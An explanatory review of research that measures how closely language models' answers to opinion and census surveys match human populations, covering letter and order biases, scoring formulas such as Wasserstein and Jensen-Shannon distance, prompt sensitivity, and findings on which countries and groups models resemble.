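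That letter was usually A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged the probability the model gave to the option labelled A. They then subtracted 1/n, the probability an unbiased model would give to A when there are n options, to get the model's "A-bias". With two options, this is 0 for an unbiased model and 0.5 for one that always picks A. Every model had a substantial A-bias, including those trained on human feedback.

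The researchers suspected that models favour the label A because so many English sentences begin with that word. To test this, they relabelled option B as "I", an even more common opening, and the small models switched to preferring I. With labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for particular positions in the list grew stronger.

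To remove these biases, the researchers averaged each model's answers over the different orders. The base models' answers were then split almost exactly evenly among the options on every question, whatever the model's size. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that always picks A will average out to an even split once each option has been listed as A equally often. An even split therefore doesn't show that a model considers the options equally likely, since it may only mean that their content made no difference.

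Chat models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were not consistently closer to the census. On average, every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of the US population or of any state. GPT-4's answers were the closest to the human answers, but they were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Census questions are an odd test of values, and a model with no information about "this person" can only guess, but an even split is a bad guess about whether a random American gave birth last year. The researchers repeated the test with opinion questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, leaving out OpenAI's models because of the cost. Every model's answers were again closer to uniform than to those of any human group.

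### Why evenly divided groups look well represented

If a model's answers are nearly uniform, it will appear to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided. For example, if a program picks one of the five answers to the jobs statement at random, 15% of its answers would have to change to match Germany's distribution, and 56% to match Jordan's. Its survey agreement score would therefore be much higher for Germany, although the program has no information about immigration or either country.

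In all the surveys they examined, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to represent that group. The relationship was roughly linear. They conclude that the scores reflect differences between the human groups more than they reflect the models.

This suggests an explanation for OpinionQA's results other than who writes the text that models learn from. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models agreed most with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic, and that models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Random answers would have produced the same ranking, because the well-represented income, ideological and religious groups gave the answers closest to uniform, while people over 65 and widowed people gave the least uniform answers of any age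 group or marital status.

The case is weaker for chat models. Santurkar and colleagues found that human-feedback training shifted models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say only that letter and order biases could have caused this shift. Before they averaged over option orders, the three chat models whose initial training had used the most computing power did not fit the pattern.

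### Whether this holds for newer models

The evenness explanation works only if models spread their answers almost evenly across the options. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found instead that the answers are too concentrated. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) had GPT-4 and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters simulate American voters. On abortion, more than 95% of members shared the same opinion in 40% of the real subgroups, compared with 80% of the simulated ones. *Machine Bias* (2025) found that models' answers vary little on any one topic and have a strong bias whose direction changes unpredictably between topics. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), most models asked to answer as one cultural group effectively used no more than about three points of a six-point scale.

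The census pattern can reverse. In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo answered as members of various subgroups, and the number of subgroups it failed to match was higher when human answers were more evenly spread.

Hu and colleagues offer an explanation based on a comparison of 13 base models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. This training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but it helped less as disagreement grew, and above a normalized entropy of about 0.8 it made predictions worse. Base training preserves a variety of opinions because it rewards a model for giving some probability to every continuation that occurs in its text, whereas human-feedback training rewards it for finding one reply that people rate highly.

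Training may not be the only cause. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found the same narrowing in the range of answers from ordinary statistical models trained on survey data. Predicting a person's answers from a few facts tends to produce answers typical of such people, and these vary less than the people's actual answers.

Most of these studies asked models to imitate people, so they don't establish that the default answers of 2026 models are equally concentrated. For models that do give concentrated answers, the original explanation fails, but the score still depends on how evenly the reference population's answers are spread. A model that always picks the same option can match at most the share of people who chose that option. On the jobs statement this limit is about 32% for Germany and 76% for Jordan, so divided countries are now at a disadvantage.

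One remedy is to compare each score with what uniform answers would have earned. In simplified form, the formula Hu and colleagues use is

S = 100 × (1 − d(people, model) / d(people, uniform))

where d is the distance between two answer distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than a uniform distribution scores 0. Ten of their 45 models scored below 0, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40.80 is well above it. At least when researchers ask for a verbalized distribution, then, the best models of early 2025 were no longer closer to people only by accident of evenness.

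### Small changes to the prompt

People's answers also change with the form of a question. People tend to agree with statements, respond differently to "forbid" than to "not allow", and in written surveys favour options near the top of the list. Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether five such changes affect nine models' answers in the same way as people's. They also tested three kinds of changes that don't affect people's answers, such as typing errors and swapped letters within words. They used 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions in total.

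No model behaved like people on all five changes, and every model reacted to some of the harmless changes. Llama 2 chat models were less sensitive than the base models to most changes that influence people, and more sensitive to misspellings. A model's score for representing Americans' opinions did not predict how closely its reactions resembled people's. For example, two versions of GPT-3.5 had almost identical scores but reacted very differently. The researchers relied on earlier studies of how people behave instead of asking people the altered questions, so they could compare only the direction of the shifts in answers, not their size.

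Khan and colleagues tested three assumptions behind cultural alignment scores on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. One was stability, the assumption that a score does not depend on trivial features of the test. They asked the models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, varying whether the options were in ascending or descending order and whether the model had to answer with an option's number or its text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

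Extrapolability means that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. The researchers had the models answer a 24-question survey as if they were people from 65 countries, grouped the countries by their results on six cultural dimensions, and checked whether fewer dimensions produced the same groups. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so this is a reason to distrust short questionnaires in general, whether people or models answer them.

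A model is steerable if prompts can reliably steer it. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as countries were from each other. A prompt optimized on examples of human answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. The comparison is somewhat harsh because each country's figure is an average of many people, and averages lie closer together than individual answers do, so a single Brazilian would also be some distance from the Brazilian average.

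Khan and colleagues also show that leaving out one answer option can change a result. Mazeika and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people from one country or another, and reported that it values human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o favoured some countries when they used a four-point scale without a midpoint. When they added "No preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries. They take this as a sign that the model values the lives equally. The model could also have been trained to avoid a sensitive question, in which case the forced choices might still predict what it would do when it had to choose.

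### Noise and signal on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (August 2026) tried to measure how much of a model's answer to the ten items of the cultural map is noise. Their twelve models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. To measure the effect of wording they used 30 prompts, which combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". To measure random variation they repeated one prompt ten times. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

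NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The three σs are standard deviations, the first over the ten repetitions, the second over the 30 prompts, and the third over the models' average answers. The ratio could be computed for 117 of the 120 model-question pairs, because refusals ruled out the other three. It was above 1 in 49 pairs (42%) and above 2 in 14. The ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but only two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

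The symbol σ_culture measures how much the models differ from each other, not how much cultures differ. Suppose the two kinds of noise add up to half a point on a ten-point scale. If the models' average answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the ratio is 0.25. If newer models agree more closely and the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the ratio rises to 2, although no model has become less consistent. Such agreement is realistic, since *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models gave very stable and similar answers to a survey of security experts, while most of them were far from the human experts.

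Under Nguyen and Ahmad's definition, a ratio above 1 therefore means that a single round of questions is not enough to reliably distinguish a model from the average of the models tested. It doesn't show whether the model's answers are too noisy to distinguish Sweden from Jordan, which would require dividing by the spread between countries.

A low ratio can also mislead. The item on homosexuality has a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because GPT-4o and three other models always gave the highest rating, 10. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first under 25 of the 29 other prompts. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 points, so many of the changes must have been small. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a test of reliability, meaning consistency, and not of whether the answers reflect culture at all.

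Their result on tone doesn't depend on the ratio. Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are about 2.4 units apart under the neutral prompts, so a friendlier or more combative prompt can move one model as far as the distance between two companies' models.

### What better elicitation changes

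Some of these problems come mainly from reading probabilities. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that chat models' written answers change less than their letter probabilities when the prompt is altered. Ahnert and colleagues measured how often a model gave the same answer when they reversed the options or replaced letters with full text, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with letter probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to write one of the valid options, and 0.76 when it replied freely and then classified its own reply. The A-bias found in the census study is therefore most serious for studies that read probabilities, including those by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues. But Khan and colleagues found shifts in written answers too.

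Another reason Ahnert and colleagues give for avoiding letter probabilities is that other methods bring simulated answers closer to those of real respondents. Verbalized distributions best reproduced the answers of groups, which is a good reason to prefer them for predicting a survey. But when the aim is to measure how far a model's default answers agree with a population's, choosing the method that gives the highest agreement would bias the test toward high agreement. It would be better to choose the method that best predicts what the model tells its users.

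Khan and colleagues don't consider survey-based evaluation fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers publish test plans in advance to prevent selective reporting. Broad findings have held up better than precise ones. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, all ten models that could be placed on the map fell on the side of self-expression values under neutral prompts, and their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues had found for OpenAI's models. Friendly and combative prompts moved the average further toward self-expression. The evidence for that general tendency is therefore fairly strong, but whether one model is closer to Sweden and another to Canada could depend on the tone of the prompt.

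## How agreement is turned into a number

Researchers haven't settled on a formula for measuring how close a model's distribution of answers is to people's. Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* lists 25 earlier studies that gave standard questionnaires to language models. Five report accuracy, two use the Wasserstein distance, and others use measures such as correlation or squared differences between averages. The choice of formula can change which of two models is rated closer to a population.

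### The main formulas

The score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced with OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each distribution as earth piled on the answer options, which lie in a row. The distance is the least work that would reshape one set of piles into the other, where moving all the earth by one option costs 1. For a question with N options, let F(k) be the share of answers that fall on the first k options. Then

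W = |F_people(1) − F_model(1)| + … + |F_people(N−1) − F_model(N−1)|

W reaches its maximum, N − 1, when everybody picks one end of the scale and the model picks the other. The survey agreement score divides W by this maximum, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over all the questions in the set Q:

A = (1/|Q|) × Σ (1 − W/(N − 1))

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because it takes the order of the options into account. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but a formula that ignores order treats both as completely wrong. The researchers numbered the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes that neighbouring options are always equally far apart. When the last option was a hedge such as "neither", they gave it the average of the other options' numbers.

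Some questions have options with no natural order, such as a list of political parties. For these, researchers can use the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions identical. If p₁ to p_N are the people's shares and m₁ to m_N the model's, then

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − m₁| + … + |p_N − m_N|)

Another family of measures comes from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

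KL(P‖M) = p₁ log(p₁/m₁) + … + p_N log(p_N/m_N)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of people's answers, P, and the distribution of the model's answers, M, is 0 when the two are identical and grows as M becomes a worse prediction of P. It is infinite if people give an answer that the model never gives. It also changes when P and M swap places, and *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* points out that the swap could change the conclusion about whether a model represents people.

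The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, R = ½(P + M):

JS = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(M‖R)

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence, and with logarithms to base 2 it runs from 0 to 1. For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues subtract the distance from 1 and average over the questions:

S = (1/n) × Σ (1 − √JS)

They note that their overall method would also work with other similarity measures. Unlike the OpinionQA score, their score ignores the order of the options.

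Majority-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is also the most common human answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) uses a version that gives partial credit for near misses. If the model's most likely answer is option i and the most common human answer is option j, the credit is 1 − |i − j|/(N − 1), where N is the number of options.

On the cultural map, the distance between a model and a country is the ordinary straight-line distance between their two points:

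d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

### One question, three models

Suppose a question has four ordered options, and 40% of people choose the first, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. Three imaginary models that have no information about these people answer the question. One assigns a 25% probability to each option. Another always gives the second option. The last always gives the first option, which happens to be the most popular.

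The uniform guesser's cumulative shares are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the people's are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The gaps of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 add up to 0.50. Dividing by 3 gives 0.167, so the score is 0.833.

If a model always gives the same answer, W is the average number of steps between that answer and the people's answers. If the model always gives the second option, 60% of people are one step away and 10% are two steps away, so W is 0.8 and the score is 0.733. If it always gives the first option, W is 1 and the score is 0.667.

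| Measure | Uniform guesser | Always second | Always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA score (higher is closer) | 0.833 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| GlobalOpinionQA score (higher is closer) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Total variation distance (lower is closer) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Gap between average answers (lower is closer) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority-answer accuracy (higher is closer) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

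Each of the three models comes first on at least one row. "Always second" gets a better Wasserstein score than "always first" because the second option is nearer the middle of opinion. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon reverse that ranking because they depend on how many people gave exactly the model's answer. "Always second" also has the same average answer as the people, 2.0, so it would be a perfect match on a measure based on averages, such as the cultural map.

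The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for both one-answer models when the people's distribution comes first in the formula. With the model's distribution first and base-2 logarithms, it is 1.74 for "always second" and 1.32 for "always first". The base of the logarithm also affects some scores. With natural logarithms, the GlobalOpinionQA score of "always first" would rise from 0.37 to 0.48.

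All of these results are correct. Counting matches is the right method for checking whether a chatbot's usual reply is also the most common human reply, but replacing a poll with simulated answers requires comparing the whole distribution. A score of 0.833 doesn't mean that a model is 83% right, because even the worst possible model on this question, which always gives the fourth option, would score 0.333.

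The same models look very different on SimBench's rescaled score, which gives a uniform distribution 0 and a perfect match 100. In a simplified form of this score, "always first" gets −200 and "always second" gets −250. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the distance between people's answers and a uniform distribution, averaged over a whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero on a question where people split evenly.

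### Scores that reward spread

The uniform guesser wins on three of the five rows without any information about the population. In one sense this result is fair, because its distribution is closer to 40/30/20/10 than a distribution with everything on one option. A model that reproduced the people's shares exactly would still beat it. But a reader who sees a higher score may wrongly conclude that the model has learned something about the people, when its answers have only become more varied.

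An experiment in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, by Williams and colleagues, shows on a small scale that a model's answers can move closer to a group's survey answers without the model learning anything about the group. The researchers steered Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, towards ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives. They used either persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a member of the group, or versions of the model trained further on Reddit posts from each group's forums. Raising the temperature only makes a model's answers more varied, but when the researchers raised it from 0.6 to 1.0, the average distance from people's World Values Survey (WVS) answers fell from 0.235 to 0.213 with persona prompts, and from 0.223 to 0.192 with further training.

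Liu and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked three open models to answer as typical members of 66 countries and territories. They scored both the letter probabilities and the percentages the models stated in words. For Qwen2.5-72B, the Wasserstein score was 0.765 with letter probabilities and 0.875 with stated percentages, but the soft accuracy of its top answer hardly differed, at 0.799 and 0.809. For Llama-3.1-70B, the Wasserstein score was higher with stated percentages, while the soft accuracy was lower. The main difference was in how spread out the answers were. Normalized entropy, which is 1 for an even split, averaged 0.77 for human answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for letter probabilities.

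Liu and colleagues also ranked the 66 countries by how closely their answers matched the percentages that another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, stated when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, about level with the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are nearly uniform, so this looks like the effect that the census study found in older models. The researchers don't rule out that the model's answers really do resemble Mongolian opinion, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

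Counting only majority answers doesn't show whether a model reflects the disagreement within a group. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that it matched the most common views of liberals and moderates. They warn that comparing only top answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats, even though it reduced their disagreement to a single answer.

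### What averaging hides

A model's large errors on different groups can cancel out when researchers pool the groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. Two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. In the first group 80% prefer A, and in the second 20% do. A model asked to answer for each group predicts the reverse, 20% for A in the first and 80% in the second. In the combined population, both the people and the model split 50/50, so the total variation distance between them is zero, even though it is 0.6 within each group.

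Such a complete reversal is unlikely in practice. Partial cancellation happens much more easily, since a model only has to err in opposite directions for different groups, for example by portraying young people as more liberal than they are and old people as more conservative.

Scoring each country separately removes this cancellation, but it can still miss whether a model gets the differences between countries right. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, had four open models simulate 300 respondents per country. They then measured how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries:

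CD = average of JS(country's answers, average of all countries' answers)

Dividing the simulated CD by the human CD shows how much of the real variation between countries the simulation keeps. At 100% the amount of variation matches, below 100% the simulation understates the differences between countries, and above 100% it exaggerates them.

Chae and colleagues tested three ways of describing simulated respondents, using six WVS questions in six countries and a personality test in three. The most detailed descriptions, which included traits, beliefs and habits, produced the lowest Wasserstein distance from real answers in seven of eight comparisons, but only 14% to 59% of the human variation between countries. Prompts that gave only the country produced 184% to 501% of that variation.

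Country-level distances barely reflect the flattening of differences between countries, because the real differences are small compared with the models' other errors. Suppose a simulator ignored nationality and gave every country the true average of all six countries' answers. Its Jensen-Shannon error on the WVS questions would be only 9.3% of the median error in the tests, and lower than that of any model the researchers tried.

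Two details weaken the case against the detailed descriptions. Chae and colleagues drew the respondents' traits without regard to country, which may explain part of the flattening. Their measure also ignores direction, so it wouldn't change if a model swapped the positions of two countries.

Averaging over questions hides differences between topics. Santurkar and colleagues identified the group that each of nine models matched best overall, then checked whether that group was also the best match on individual topics. On average across traits such as religion and income, it was the best match on only 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. For example, a model closest to liberals overall may be closest to conservatives on religion.

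### How answers hang together

People's answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A score that compares one question at a time does not test whether a model reproduces these links.

*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses satisfaction and happiness to illustrate the problem. A simulator may match the share of people who are satisfied and the share who are happy, but still get wrong which answers come from the same person. Suppose half of a population is satisfied and the same half is happy. A simulator that flips a coin for each question matches both shares, but a quarter of its respondents are satisfied and unhappy, a combination that doesn't occur in the real population.

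*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a similar procedure as a baseline, drawing each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. Of the baselines tested, this one was the strongest on answer distributions and the weakest on correlations. When researchers score one question at a time, no model can beat it except by chance, even though none of its simulated respondents has a coherent outlook.

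Williams and colleagues tested whether the method that comes closest to people's answers on single questions also reproduces the links between questions. Their models answered 193 WVS questions 500 times each. On single questions, the further training came closer, with an average distance of 0.198 from people's answers compared with 0.219 for persona prompts. To measure the links, they calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered answers, then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. The resulting table shows, for example, whether groups that are prouder of their country also trust its army more. They made one table from the human data and one for each steering method, then correlated the human table with each of the others.

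A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated table had the same pattern as the human one. Persona prompts reached 0.158 and the further training only 0.090. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, the correlations were 0.240 and −0.018. Shuffling the groups' averages at random gave about 0, and comparing two random halves of the human respondents gave 0.999.

Persona prompts reproduced the links slightly better than further training did, although they did worse on single questions. This reversal isn't clear-cut, because further training had a smaller average error in the size of the question-level correlations (0.638 compared with 0.679). It is clearer that both methods were far from the human pattern. The test is limited because it covers one small model and each correlation rests on only ten group averages. The groups also overlap, since a German can also be a woman and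 a conservative. The models answered each question separately, so there were no simulated individuals whose answers the researchers could correlate.

Libovický's experiment comes closer to testing individuals. Libovický asked a model 143 WVS questions in a single conversation and treated each conversation as one respondent. Four small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from the Llama, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen families answered in English, German and Czech. The human data came from the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

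To compare the links between answers, Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance:

D = ‖C_people − C_model‖

Each C is a table of correlations between all pairs of questions, calculated across respondents for people and across conversations for a model. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which measures a table's overall size using the squares of its entries. D ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between the six countries and from about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people, so even the closest model was further from the human pattern than any two countries were from each other.

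Mistral came closest to American averages when it reasoned before answering and the researcher sampled its answers at random. Its mean squared difference from those averages was 0.022, similar to the differences between Western countries, which ranged from 0.009 to 0.024. But it did poorly at reproducing how people's answers correlate with each other. Its self-correlation distance was 1.62, and its answers were more strongly linked than people's. Llama 3 under the same conditions was further from the averages, at 0.059, but had a smaller self-correlation distance of 1.29. Across all the tests, closer averages tended to go with less human patterns of correlation between answers, and the two distances had a correlation of −0.389.

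A model's answers may be too consistent partly because, in a single conversation, it can see its earlier answers and adjust later ones to fit. People in an interview can do this too, but only from memory.

The same experiment compared two common formulas, the mean squared difference and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their correlation across all models, languages and countries was 0.465. It was 0.832 for Mistral but only 0.276 for Llama 3, so the choice of formula would matter more in a study of Llama 3.

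The way Libovický obtained the answers also changed the results. Always taking the most likely wording, instead of sampling, put every model further from American averages, with or without reasoning. For Mistral with reasoning, the mean squared difference rose from 0.022 to 0.188, which is more than the difference between any two of the six countries. Reasoning had no consistent effect. With sampling, it cut Mistral's difference from 0.041 to 0.022 but raised EuroLLM's from 0.059 to 0.125.

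Other researchers have also found that models get the links between answers wrong. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work by Moon and colleagues, who found that neither persona prompts nor further training reproduces the correlations in the WVS. It also cites a study in which an ordinary statistical model, without a language model, did as well as the best simulated respondents.

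### Reading a reported score

A score of 0.8 could come from a good model or from a uniform guesser, so readers need something to compare it with. Two useful baselines are a uniform distribution and the average of all the populations in the study. Differences between groups of people also help. Santurkar and colleagues compared each of their 60 demographic groups with the US population as a whole, and every group was closer to it than any of the nine models was. A ceiling shows how well a perfect simulator could do. *Plausible but Not Valid* estimates one by scoring the real answers of 100 people against those of all 263 people in its data, the same way it scores a model's answers.

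Both sides of the comparison also contain sampling error. If half of a group holds some view, the share in a random sample of 350 people will usually be within about 5 percentage points of the truth, but the share in a sample of 15 can easily be off by 25. Because a distance can't be negative, this noise makes even a perfect model look somewhat wrong, and more so for small groups. Part of a minority's apparent under-representation may therefore come from the size of its sample. To find the groups a model represents worst, *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which mentions groups of these two sizes, ranks groups by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the distance, so that a tiny group doesn't top the list by chance.

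A stable score also requires enough samples from each model. In Libovický's tests, the mean squared difference became stable after about 100 conversations, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Most of the earlier studies Libovický lists used one to ten samples.

A study should state its formula in full, including the base of the logarithm and whether it uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root. Readers can have more confidence in a ranking that stays the same when the formula changes. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for answers that a model leaves out. Suppose a group splits 70/20/10 over three options and a model predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model assigns zero probability to an answer that one person in ten chose.

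The score should measure agreement with the same population the claim is about. A close match with US adults is weak evidence of a close match with Americans over 65, and Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers who draw conclusions about subgroups to report how many people are in each subgroup. They also point out that the right summary depends on the claim, and can be an average over all answers, an average over groups or the result for the worst-served group.

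A steered score depends on how the researchers chose the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of describing a group and, for each question, kept whichever gave the highest agreement. Under this rule, variation in a model's answers can by itself raise the score, because only the closest answer counts. Someone who uses the model with a single prompt should expect lower agreement.

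## Which populations models have been found to match

When a prompt names no country or group, most models' answers are closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. Within those countries, recent models tend to match educated, well-off and less religious people best. But even the closest population can give very different answers from the model. It is unclear how much of this pattern comes from the text models learn from, from later training, and from how researchers measure agreement.

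### Groups within the United States

In OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew questions with those of 60 American groups. For scale, they also measured how closely groups of people agree with each other on contested topics. Most of the models agreed with the US public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change.

Human-feedback training generally lowered agreement. The table gives the scores of five OpenAI models. Ada and davinci are base models, and the three whose names start with "text" were trained further.

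| Group | ada | davinci | text-ada-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.702 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.696 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.688 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
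| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

Ada, a small and early model, had the highest score of all nine for every ideological and income group. This is more likely because its answers were near-uniform, which the census study found earns high scores, than because it had the best grasp of American opinion. A steering test supports this explanation. Models generally moved closer to a group when the prompt described that group. Ada was the only exception, as one would expect if the content of a prompt made little difference to its answers.

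A model that "leans liberal" agrees more with liberals than with other ideological groups, but another model may agree with liberals even more. In the table, text-davinci-003 agreed more with liberals (0.721) than with very conservative people (0.661), but ada agreed with liberals more than text-davinci-003 did.

Santurkar and colleagues found that models shifted towards the views of liberal and wealthy people after feedback training, but the shift is clear only in text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The other three feedback-trained models, including one from AI21 Labs, still best matched people with the lowest incomes and, by ideology, moderates or conservatives.

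Text-davinci-003 scored badly partly because its answers were concentrated on single options. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no sizeable group of Americans did. All nine models poorly matched older people, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

Steering helped only a little when the researchers tried it with 22 groups, such as Republicans, Jews and Southerners, on 500 especially contentious questions. Most models improved by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst were still matched worst afterwards. Text-davinci-002 had the smallest remaining gap between groups.

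### Countries in GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues asked one Anthropic model 2,556 questions. Its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

A model's answers sometimes differed widely even from those of the population they matched best. On one question, about whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of people in Turkey and 83.08% of people in Russia chose it. The model's answer was therefore closer to Americans' answers than to Russians', but Americans' answers were closer to those of people in Turkey than to the model's.

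When the prompt asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers became most similar overall to those of people in that country. This overall similarity masked serious errors on individual questions. When asked about sex between unmarried adults with no country mentioned, the model gave "depends on the situation" a probability of 67.3% and "morally unacceptable" only 0.8%. When asked how a Russian would answer, it gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%.

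Real Russians were divided, and about 31% called such sex unacceptable, roughly the same share as Americans. The model's written reply cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity as reasons for its choice, and attributed the disapproval to most Russians. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on too little text about particular countries to learn more than superficial associations.

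Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closest to those of the populations that speak those languages. When the questions were in Russian, the answers were still closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. The model translated the questions itself, but native speakers on the research team checked the translations.

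### OpenAI's models on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They averaged each model's answers over ten descriptions of the respondent, except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before the tests were complete. The models were nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African and Islamic ones. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4 to Australia, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4o to Finland. All four were furthest from Jordan.

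All five models were on the self-expression side of the map, which is associated with tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, with no consistent trend by release date. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average.

The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. This brought their answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, the average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. The effect varied widely between countries.

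| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

GPT-4o's default answers matched Finland almost exactly, but its answers "as a Finn" were further from Finland than its default answers were from the average country. A good default match is therefore no evidence that a model knows much about the population it matches. Exaggeration may partly explain the poor match "as a Finn". Chae and colleagues found it in other models when prompts named only a country. If GPT-4o also overstates what is distinctive about each nation, the prompt could push its answers well past Finland's real position.

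### "Which Humans?"

The cultural map uses only ten questions. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) used 262 variables from wave 7 of the WVS, covering 94,278 people in 65 nations. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT and treated these answers as one more country.

A cluster analysis, which groups countries by the similarity of their answers, put GPT closest to the United States and Uruguay. A group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands was next closest. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were the furthest away.

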